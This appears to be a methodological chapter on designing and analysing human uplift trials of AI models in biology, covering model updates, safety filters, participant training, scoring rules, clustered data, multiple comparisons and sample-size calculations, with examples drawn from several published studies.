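### What the two biology studies did

Hong and colleagues added new models during their laboratory trial. The AI arm began on 26 June 2025 with the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants in that arm got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

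The researchers randomised all 153 people in one batch, so both arms worked through the same calendar weeks and everyone in the AI arm got each new model at the same time. The comparison with search was therefore fair, but it measured the effect of a changing set of models, and participants had GPT-5 for less than a third of the trial.

The additions also make it harder to compare tasks. Participants could start the last task only from day 23, so they had GPT-5 for 12 of the 17 days on which they could work on it. Someone who finished the cell-culture task in July did so without GPT-5. If AI had helped more with the last task, the reason could have been the task or the newer model. Analyzing the periods before and after day 28 separately would not settle the question, because the people still working on a task by then had not yet succeeded at it, and AI may have affected who they were.

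Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through their benchmark study to imitate real conditions. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant impact on the results. This suggests that the addition had little effect on the main finding, but it is weak evidence about Opus 4 itself, because a 20-point increase in its users' scores would have raised the average across all participants by only about 2 points.

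Two features of the written tasks further reduced the risk that the model change would skew the results. Each person alternated between the two conditions, so both should have been used before and after the change. The rule of working on whichever test had the fewest completed tasks also kept most tests progressing at a similar pace, so the new model was less likely to affect one much more than the others. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of expert knowledge, for which the researchers stopped collecting data early after a few participants found its questions online.

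### Whether to freeze or update

Freezing the AI system during the study means that the result applies to one known version. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model does, and an average over earlier models is a poor substitute. Other researchers can also try to repeat the study if that version still exists.

The argument for updating the model during a trial is that real users switch to better models when they can, as an attacker would have done in August 2025. A fixed model also becomes outdated quickly. When Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Updating during the trial reduced the gap between the tested models and the newest ones by a few weeks at most, so it did more to make the trial realistic than to keep its result current.

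For a study that lasts a few days, freezing the AI system is the better choice because it has almost no downside. In a study that lasts months, researchers need to freeze the system if they want to make a claim about a named model. If the claim is about what people could do with the best public models at the time, they can allow updates, provided that everyone gets each update on the same day. Either way, the researchers should write the rule down in advance. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that SPIRIT-AI, a standard for planning medical trials of AI, already requires a plan for handling model updates.

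In a post for METR, a co-author of the laboratory trial counted four frontier model launches during the trial. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year or, if policymakers need constant evidence, running one continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. A continuous trial would also have to keep recruiting people to the search arm, so that each model has a comparison group from the same period.

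### How much of the model's ability participants reach

Two studies can use the same frozen version of an AI system and still find different uplift if one makes it easier for participants to get good answers.

#### One model or several

Participants in both biology studies could use several companies' models. Zhang and colleagues argue that studies of a single model miss an important part of real use, because people can check one model's answer against another's or turn to a second model when the first refuses. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's models produced 42% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process), Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%.

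Those shares show which models people used, but not which ones helped them. If success rises from 25% to 40% when participants can use three companies' models, none of the companies can tell how much its own model contributed. To measure this, a company needs an arm with only its model. To measure what its model adds for people who already have the competitors' models, it needs one arm with the competitors' models and another with those models plus its own.

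#### Safety filters on or off

Many providers run safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Hong and colleagues used models without these classifiers. Participants in the benchmark study faced some safeguards, but 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. That figure is self-reported, and a novice may not notice when a model has left something out.

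A study with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer can get from the model. With the filters off, it comes closer to measuring what the model could provide if someone defeated or removed its protections, although the model may still refuse because of how its developer trained it. Running both arms lets researchers estimate how much uplift the filters remove. Suppose 25% of participants succeed with search alone, 30% with search and a filtered model, and 40% with search and an unfiltered model. The filters then remove 10 of the 15 percentage points of uplift. This estimate holds only for people like the participants, and a determined attacker might regain some of those 10 points.

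#### Training and practice

All participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in AI use before random assignment. They practised writing prompts, using image and document tools, and dealing with facts the AI had made up, but the course did not use examples from the study's own tasks. Even after this training, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

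People who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). Practice could still help, because people choose how much to use a chatbot, and those who are stuck may ask it the most questions.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with traditional resources or with an LLM. The LLM raised performance on average, but the gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check its answers. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained, and some people with weak AI skills did worse with the LLM. Anand and Idan recommend short training for staff. Their finding suggests such training could help, but people skilled with AI may also differ in ways a short course would not change.

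Trials that randomise guidance have had mixed results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews one in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Compared with lecture slides alone, an AI assistant raised test scores by 0.86 standard deviations when students also had a structured method for prompting it, but by only 0.09 when they did not. In another trial, 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto, and neither ChatGPT alone nor ChatGPT with brief written guidance improved their exam results. The second trial was much larger, but its guidance was less extensive. Both trials tested students afterwards without AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how training affects people while they use it.

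Researchers should measure AI skill before random assignment, because members of the AI arm will improve with practice. They can then balance the arms on skill, or report the uplift separately for weak and strong users. They can also admit only skilled users, but the result then applies only to people like them.

#### Help from expert prompters

A study can also give participants prompts written by specialists, or a coach who knows the model well but not the subject. In the physician trial described earlier, the researchers refined a prompt for GPT-4 working alone, while the doctors had to write their own. Giving half of those doctors the refined prompt would have tested whether poor prompting held them back.

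If people in the AI arm get coaching, the search arm needs equivalent coaching, or the benefit of coaching will be counted as part of the model's effect. Suppose a coach raises success from 25% to 32% in the search arm and from 40% to 55% in the AI arm. The model then adds 23 percentage points among people with a coach, but comparing coached AI users with uncoached searchers would give 30.

### Present use and later skilled use

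One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users can apply AI to a task now with how well they could apply the same model after a few more years of practice, which often matters more for safety. A study of untrained users measures the first. Users can become more skilled even when the model's weights are frozen, so the uplift can grow after the study ends.

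The post for METR similarly notes that the laboratory trial measured the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. It adds that other companies may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what more proficient novices could do, and warn against treating their result as a worst case.

If a study gives people several tasks in random order, it can get some idea of how much more the AI could help them as they gain experience. Suppose the AI arm leads the search arm by 8 points on the first task and by 20 on the fifth, with an average lead of 14. If the lead is still growing at the end, even 20 points probably understates the lead for experienced users. If it levels off after the third task, more practice of the same kind may add little, though better training or new tools could still increase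 the lead. An arm of trained users with expert prompts gives a more direct estimate, but it is limited to the techniques the experts know at the time.

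## Choosing tasks, scoring the work and analysing the scores

A study needs a task that resembles the activity of interest and a score that measures how much a model helps with it. It is hard to have both because realistic work can take weeks and is difficult to mark, while a test that a computer marks in seconds may leave out the part people find hardest.

### Written answers or physical work

Written tasks are cheap and safe, and each participant can do many of them. But they don't show whether a participant could carry out what he or she wrote. Matthew Walsh (2024) made this objection to an OpenAI study, described below, that tested how well people could find information about biological threats, not whether they could create one.

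Physical work tests practical skill, but each person can produce only one or two results. It can also hide a gain in knowledge, because someone with a perfect plan may still spill the sample.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. Everyone could try twice, and an instrument then tested the final sample for the intended product.

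| People who succeeded | Internet | Internet and ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Made a product that the instrument detected | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group scored 40 percentage points higher on the first measure and 20 points higher on the other two. One person in each group finished every step but had no detectable product, so finishing the procedure did not guarantee success. With five people per group, these gaps are weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the 40-point one (one person against three) about half the time.

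The paper acknowledges this and argues that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and concentrate on describing how people use the model. In the paper's early trials, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with video and voice got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but volunteers found its long answers slow to read. Such details can explain why a model helps or fails, but a developer deciding whether to release it still needs an estimate of how much it helps.

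### Whole tasks or separate steps

A score for the whole task shows how many people finish, but not where the others fail. Suppose a model raises success on each of the first four steps from 50% to 80%, but nobody in either arm can do the fifth. The whole-task score is then zero in both arms, so the model appears not to help.

Scoring each step separately would show the help people got with the first four, but not whether they can join the steps together, which includes noticing that an earlier step has gone wrong.

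Step scores can also mislead when people have to pass one step before they attempt the next, as in the Los Alamos pilot. On the second day of the first attempt, one of the four people using the internet passed, as did three of the five using ChatGPT. The internet group's fifth member had failed on the first day. The researchers were therefore comparing only people who had passed the first step, rather than the full groups they had randomly assigned.

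A helpful model can look harmful at a later step if the success rate counts only the people who reached that step. Suppose that 50 of 100 people with search pass step one, and 40 of those pass step two. Of 100 people with search and a model, 80 pass step one and 56 of those pass step two. The success rate at step two is 80% with search and 70% with the model, even though more people finished with the model. The rate may be lower only because the model helped weaker people pass step one.

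*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This means giving everyone a sound starting sample for each segment. Every comparison then includes all participants, in the arms to which the researchers assigned them.

### Pass marks, graded marks and difficulty

Pass/fail scoring makes sense when the task has a natural threshold, such as whether a program runs, but it gives a near miss the same score as a blank page. Graded marks record partial progress, although a rise from 3 to 4 out of 10 may leave a plan as unworkable as before.

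The scoring rule can greatly change how large an effect looks. In three of the tests that Zhang and colleagues used, each question listed several statements, and participants had to pick out every correct one. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 55% of the time will get all five right about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). At 70% per statement, that rises to about 17%. A 15-point gain in judging single statements therefore more than triples the score when all five judgements must be right.

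The strict score suits work in which one mistake ruins the result, and the score per statement shows how much people's knowledge increases. Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many changes each answer needed to be correct, and answers from people with models needed fewer on all three tests.

The difficulty of a task matters as much as how it is marked. If almost nobody can do the task, both groups score near zero (a floor effect). This happened on one coding task in the same study, where both groups scored zero, and it also limited the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. If almost everybody can do the task with search alone, the model has little room to help (a ceiling effect).

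The Los Alamos task was too easy in this sense, since three of the five people without AI finished it. They succeeded partly because a specialist gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers advise choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. This makes a large effect easy to see, but people with the model may also fail a task that hard. A pilot with a few people in each group can show whether the task is too easy or too hard before the main study begins.

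The researchers also suggest making a task harder with tight time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. These changes are easier than finding a new task, but they may turn the study into a test of troubleshooting.

### Graders and outcomes chosen in advance

Blinding stops graders from favouring an arm, but it doesn't make them consistent. If blinded graders wrongly fail 10% of good answers and wrongly pass 10% of bad ones in both arms, true success rates of 25% and 40% appear as 30% and 42%. The measured uplift is then 12 percentage points instead of 15.

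Two people should grade at least a sample of the same answers. The percentage on which they agree can overstate how consistently they grade. If each passes 90% of answers, they will agree on about 82 out of 100 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieve. If they agree on 90, kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

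A clear scoring rule helps more than extra graders. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) had to decide which replies counted as declining to answer. Two of them first agreed that blanks, random typing and "I don't know" counted, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" did not. They then agreed on nearly every reply. The team had also planned to check this work with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but dropped the idea because both models were unreliable at this apparently simple task. Researchers who want a model to grade thousands of answers should first compare its grades with human grades on a few hundred.

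Machines can apply some rules with perfect consistency, as the instrument did at Los Alamos, but people still need to choose the rules carefully. For example, an automatic marker that accepts only fractions will reject a correct decimal, which could bias the comparison if chatbot users copy decimals more often.

Researchers should choose the main outcome, the marking rule and the analysis before they see any results, and register them publicly. Otherwise they can try several outcomes and report the most impressive. Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that paying people for accuracy would make them decline to answer more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it. Because it was on record, they could not replace it unnoticed with an exploratory finding that reached statistical significance.

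### OpenAI's 2024 study and the dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI's early study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (31 January 2024) shows why the choice of a main outcome matters. It reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy on tasks related to biological threats. The result is now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

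The study involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with student-level knowledge. Some in each group had only the internet, and the others also had GPT-4. The participants worked alone on written tasks covering five stages of creating a threat. The researchers measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult people found the work. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the average gains on ten-point scales.

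| Gain from GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more than the students, but their expertise may not be the reason. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), the experts used a research version of GPT-4 without the usual safeguards. If the students used the ordinary version, the difference could come from the people, the model or both.

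OpenAI described the gains as too small to be conclusive. Critics objected to its correction for multiple comparisons, which, as Walsh explains, changed what counted as statistically significant.

Such a correction is needed because running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. Five measures, five stages and two groups of people allow 50 comparisons. If a model has no effect, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the usual threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, with 50 independent tests, and 40% with ten.

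The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This prevents most false alarms but also makes real effects easier to miss, especially in a small study.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. They count every result as significant up to the last one that falls below its threshold. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.008, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.30. The first four are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only the first is significant under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.01 for every test.

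Neither method is needed when researchers choose a single main outcome in advance. The critics of OpenAI had a good point here. *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes a news report, according to which a footnote in the study described GPT-4's benefit to total accuracy, across all participants, as statistically significant. So the same data supported "not conclusive" when the researchers corrected for many comparisons and "significant" when they looked at one total. A total is a sensible main outcome when a model might help a little at every stage. But it counts fully as evidence only if researchers choose it before seeing the data, because a total is also one more outcome they could try afterwards.

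The corrections are also designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but in a safety study, missing a real danger may be worse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argues that even a tiny effect could matter greatly for biological weapons. He was also not much reassured by OpenAI's analysis of whether participants crossed a threshold, because a real group could work together for much longer and learn by trial and error. Changing the correction would not address his argument, which is about what the study can predict.

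### What the benchmark study found

Zhang and colleagues tested later models on eight sets of biology tasks, or benchmarks, and found much larger gains. Ten people without scientific training alternated between conditions on the written tests, while 47 with technical training did the coding and other long tasks in separate groups. Participants had up to an hour and a half per question on most of the written tests and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

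Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. If the baseline is exactly 5%, that interval implies accuracy with models of 12% to 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline. The gain is substantial even at the lower end, but "between 7 and 22 percentage points" describes its size more clearly than "4.16 times more accurate".

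#### The test with no gain

People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was Long-Form Virology, a long design task on which the internet-only group averaged 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper for this task, and they suggest that this left the models little to add.

The two groups tied on the first part, people with models did better on the fourth, and people without them did better on the second, third and fifth. If having the paper were the whole explanation, we would expect similar scores on every part. The models may have helped with some parts and distracted people on others, or the pattern may be noise, since only about 15 people did the task.

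#### Comparison with experts

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The novices averaged 41.3% against the experts' 31.0% on the human-pathogen test, and 27.7% against 22.2% on the virology test. The experts did better on a molecular biology test, averaging 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

The experts could use any resources except AI and their colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. The results therefore show that novices with models can match experts when the novices have more time. To find out whether the models alone can bring novices to expert level, researchers would have to give both groups the same time, and preferably include experts who also have the models.

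#### Comparison with the models alone

The models often beat the people using them, though not on every test.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, people with models scored only about half as high as the models alone. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some novices may have rejected good answers. But deferring helps only when the model is more reliable than the person, as shown by Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, described below.

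The apparent advantage of people on Humanity's Last Exam is uncertain because some participants found its questions online, which could have raised the human scores, and because data collection ended early, leaving only 18 questions with one participant each.

A model-alone score also depends on how researchers test the model. Zhang and colleagues gave the models most written questions without examples or a chance to revise, and on Long-Form Virology they counted refusals as zero. Two of the four models refused most or all of that task, which lowered the average. The researchers had also accidentally left out of the human version an instruction worth three of the ten marks for one part, so they marked people out of seven and the models out of ten. People outscored the average model on this task, but the comparison is weak evidence of who was better at it.

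Choosing the best of several models after seeing the scores creates the opposite bias, because luck will usually have slightly inflated the top score. A fair comparison requires researchers to specify the model, the prompt and the treatment of refusals in advance, and to apply the same marking scheme to people and models.

### Why many answers from ten people are not many observations

The six written benchmarks contained 206 questions. According to the study's plan, two people answered each question on five of the benchmarks and one person answered each question on Humanity's Last Exam, which makes 394 answers. Ten people gave all of these answers, about 39 each.

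Treating these as 394 separate observations would exaggerate how much the study reveals about novices in general, because the data are clustered. Answers from the same person resemble each other because that person is quick, careful or good with chatbots. Different people's answers to the same question also resemble each other because the question is easy or hard.

Having each participant alternate between conditions largely cancels out differences in ability, but it does not remove differences in how much people gain from a model.

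Suppose accuracy is 10% with search and 25% with models, with 197 answers in each condition. If we treat every answer as independent, the standard error of the 15-point gain is about 3.7 points. Now suppose the true gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only ten people, this variation adds uncertainty of 10/√10, or 3.2 points. The combined standard error is √(3.7² + 3.2²) = 4.9 points, about a third more than when we treated every answer as independent.

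Asking the same ten people ten times as many questions would reduce the total to about 3.4 points, but adding even more questions could never reduce it below 3.2. Collecting the original number of answers, 394, from 100 people would reduce it to about 3.9. More questions are enough to support a claim about these ten people, but the study needs more novices to support a claim about novices in general.

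#### Mixed models and clustered errors

The simplest correct analysis reduces each person to one number, their gain, which is their score with models minus their score with search. If ten people's gains average 15 points with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 15/√10 = 4.7. With so few people, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96, so it runs from about 4 to 26 points. This method is easy to check, but it becomes awkward when people answer different questions or different numbers of them.

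A mixed model handles uneven data by estimating several sources of variation together. For right-or-wrong answers, it can take this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × T + person + (person's extra gain × T) + question

T is 1 when the person has access to the models and 0 otherwise, and b is the average effect of access. The "person" and "question" terms account for differences in ability and difficulty, and the "person's extra gain" term allows some people to benefit more than others. e^b is an odds ratio.

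To get clustered standard errors, the researcher fits an ordinary regression but calculates the uncertainty from how the errors vary between people, not between single answers. This method needs fewer assumptions about the pattern of variation, but it usually understates the uncertainty when there are only about ten people. Zhang and colleagues used mixed models to study the style and content of people's responses, with clustered errors as one of the fallbacks if a model failed to fit.

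Mixed models can produce figures that seem inconsistent with the raw averages. The adjusted accuracy with AI was just over 17%, yet novices with AI averaged more than 25% on at least six of the eight benchmarks. An adjusted figure may describe a typical question rather than the average over all questions. If 2% of people get one question right and 60% get another right, the average is 31%, but a question halfway between them on the log-odds scale has a success rate of about 15%. A paper should therefore print the raw scores for each arm next to the adjusted ones.

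Sparse data cause a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate from their statistical models that AI raised the share of responses that corrected major errors by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. But only 17% of participants with AI ever corrected a major error, compared with 10% without it. The two figures measure different things, and the researchers warn against using the second to compare the conditions. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile, and the 37-point estimate deserves little weight until another study finds a similar effect.

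### Performance after the AI is removed

Most uplift studies measure people only while they can use the model. This is enough for someone who will always have it, but a student may later sit an exam without it, and a doctor may lose access to it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials that also tested people after the assistance ended. Participants solved fraction problems in two trials and answered reading questions in the third. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session, and the rest worked without AI. The researchers then took the model away, and everyone answered the same three questions unaided.

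| Trial | Correct on the final questions, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

GPT-5 had raised scores while people could use it, so a study that stopped there would have reported only a benefit.

The 17-point loss in the first trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. Weaker participants therefore stayed in the AI group and lowered its final score. In the second trial, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test taken before the session, which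 removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The loss fell to about 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 12.

Skipping explains part of the loss, because the researchers marked skipped questions as wrong. In the second trial, the extra skips could account for up to half of the 6 points, although the difference in skipping was statistically significant only in the other two trials. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so people who had just watched GPT-5 do the work may have seen little reason to continue. Offering a prize for correct answers would help show whether they had become less able to answer the questions or only less willing to try.

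In the second trial, later scores also varied with how people used the model. Those who mainly asked for answers scored 65%, those who asked for hints scored 76%, and those who reported not using it scored 89%. Because people chose how to use the model, their use may not have caused these differences. The non-users did better than the control group, who also had no AI, which suggests that they were more able or more motivated to begin with. Only a trial that randomly assigns people to get hints or answers could show that hints are safer.

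The control group also got more practice, because they worked through every problem themselves and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Their lead may therefore reflect learning that the AI group missed rather than damage to skills the AI group already had. Adding a third group that spent the same time on an unrelated task would distinguish these explanations. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final questions came immediately after, so the trials did not test whether the effect lasts or grows.

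If people give up more easily just after losing access to a chatbot, a study in which the same people alternate between conditions may record unusually poor work without AI and so overstate the uplift. Researchers can check for this by comparing people's first internet-only task with the internet-only tasks they do straight after a task with the model.

### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

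An accuracy score counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. But a patient who is confidently mistaken about what is wrong may be less likely to call a doctor than one who admits not knowing.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total to see whether AI changes how often people decline to answer. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people leave any question unanswered. They chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so following its advice was a mistake and good information could not explain a fall in "I don't know" answers.

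In their fourth experiment, without money at stake, the results were as follows.

| | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available | 11% | 2% | 87% |

The first two columns come from the paper, and the third is the remainder. Access to AI lowered accuracy by 17 points but raised wrong answers by 47 points, because people answered questions they would otherwise have skipped. In an earlier experiment, participants were asked about their confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

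The effect was smaller but did not disappear when people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. People declined to answer 8% of the time with AI, against 41% without it. At the average rates of correct and wrong answers, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 36 cents. The pattern was similar in the last experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically.

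The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these experiments do not estimate the effect of an ordinary assistant. Newer models answered several of the questions correctly, and nobody knows whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, where the models usually helped, both groups were overconfident, but people with AI were less so. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI.

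An assistant that is usually right can still increase the number of mistakes. Suppose people with search get 40% of questions right, leave 40% blank and get 20% wrong. With a model, they get 50% right, leave 10% blank and get 40% wrong. Accuracy rises by 10 points, but the number of wrong answers doubles. If a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good, people are worse off with the model.

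A study can measure this only if it lets people leave a question blank and records blanks separately from wrong answers. How much harm a mistake does depends on how the answer will be used, so researchers should report the correct, wrong and blank answers for each arm and let readers apply their own weights. If they also want a single score, they should set the penalty for a wrong answer in advance and tell participants what it is, because people who expect no penalty have an incentive to guess.

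## How many participants are needed, and what a null result shows

A study with a good task and a fair scoring rule can still miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. The worked example from earlier sections, with 100 people per arm and true success rates of 25% and 40%, has only about 63% power, so more than a third of such trials would find no significant difference.

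### Calculating the sample size

Suppose each arm has n people and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then

√(V/n), where V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true difference in a bell-shaped curve, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

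p₂ − p₁ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × V / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For 25% against 40%, V is 0.1875 + 0.24 = 0.4275, so n = 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 people per arm.

| Success with search | Success with search and model | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 55 |
| 25% | 40% | 150 |
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
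| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so cutting the gain from 15 points to 5 multiplies the required sample by about eight. Detecting a doubling of the success rate also takes many more people when success is rare, rising from 55 per arm at a baseline of 25% to 2,300 at a baseline of 1%.

Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and adds about a third to the sample. A one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about a fifth fewer people at 80% power, but it cannot show that a model made people perform worse. The formula is only approximate when researchers expect a handful of successes, so they should then check its result by simulation.

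Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 25 people per arm, the measured difference in the worked example would have to exceed about 26 points to be significant, so any significant result in favor of AI would overstate the true 15-point benefit by at least 70%.

### Differences in uplift and extra arms

Showing that a model helps one group more than another takes many more people than showing that it helps. Suppose a study has N people in total and scores in every group have the same variance, s². To measure uplift, researchers compare two arms of N/2 people, and the variance of the difference is 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N. To compare the uplift of two equal groups, such as novices and experts, they need two arms in each group, with N/4 people per arm. Each arm contributes 4s²/N, so the total variance is 16s²/N. This is four times as large, so the study needs four times as many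 people to detect an effect of the same size. Detecting a 15-point uplift takes about 300 people in total, and detecting a 15-point difference in uplift takes about 1,200.

Differences in uplift are often smaller than the uplift itself, so detecting them takes even more participants. In the earlier example, the model added 15 points for novices (25% to 40%) and 20 for experts (60% to 80%). Detecting that 5-point difference would take about 2,600 people in each of the four sets, or 10,400 altogether.

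Adding a third arm increases the total from 300 to 450 people if every arm keeps 150. If the researchers compare two models with search and apply a Bonferroni correction, each arm needs about 180 people, or 540 in total. If they also compare the models with each other, the total rises to about 600. If they only compare each model with search, making the search arm 1.4 times as large as each model arm reduces the total by about 3%. These figures assume 15-point gaps in success rates. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models, with success rates of 40% and 45%, would require about 1,530 people per arm.

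### A trial that expected more success

The sample size for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was based on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. The 153 novices had eight weeks in the laboratory, with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025.

The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Not everyone attempted all of them, because participants could choose what to work on and had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. The researchers gave people goals and a stocked laboratory, but no protocols or technical training, and allowed unlimited attempts. The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

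Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating success on the core tasks, using pilot work and assuming that people who succeeded at cell culture would tend to succeed at virus production. The simulations gave expected completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Detecting this difference with 90% power required about 75 people per arm using a one-sided 5% test, and would have required about 90 using a two-sided test.

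| Task | Expected, internet / AI | Observed, internet / AI | Observed difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | – | 78% / 82% | 4 (−9 to 17) |
| Cell culture | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% | 14 (−2 to 28) |
| Molecular cloning | 59% / 86% | 18% / 16% | −3 (−15 to 9) |
| Virus production | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% | 6 (−5 to 18) |
| Measuring RNA | – | 7% / 10% | 4 (−6 to 13) |
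| All three core tasks | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% | −1 (−10 to 7) |

Five of the 76 people in the internet arm completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 in the AI arm. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value was 0.76, well above the 0.05 threshold.

The plan's estimate of success in the internet arm was nearly right for cell culture but more than three times too high for both cloning and virus production. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed internet success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.0 (12% success with AI) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3.0 (about 17% success).

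Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could change the main result substantially. If two more AI users had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The summary also describes the chance of completing all three tasks as the product of the chances for each one. If the tasks were independent, only about 1% of the internet arm and 2% of the AI arm would be expected to complete all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and probably because the same able people did well at everything. The result therefore depended heavily on which arm a few such people happened to join.

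### Everyone assigned, or only those who attended

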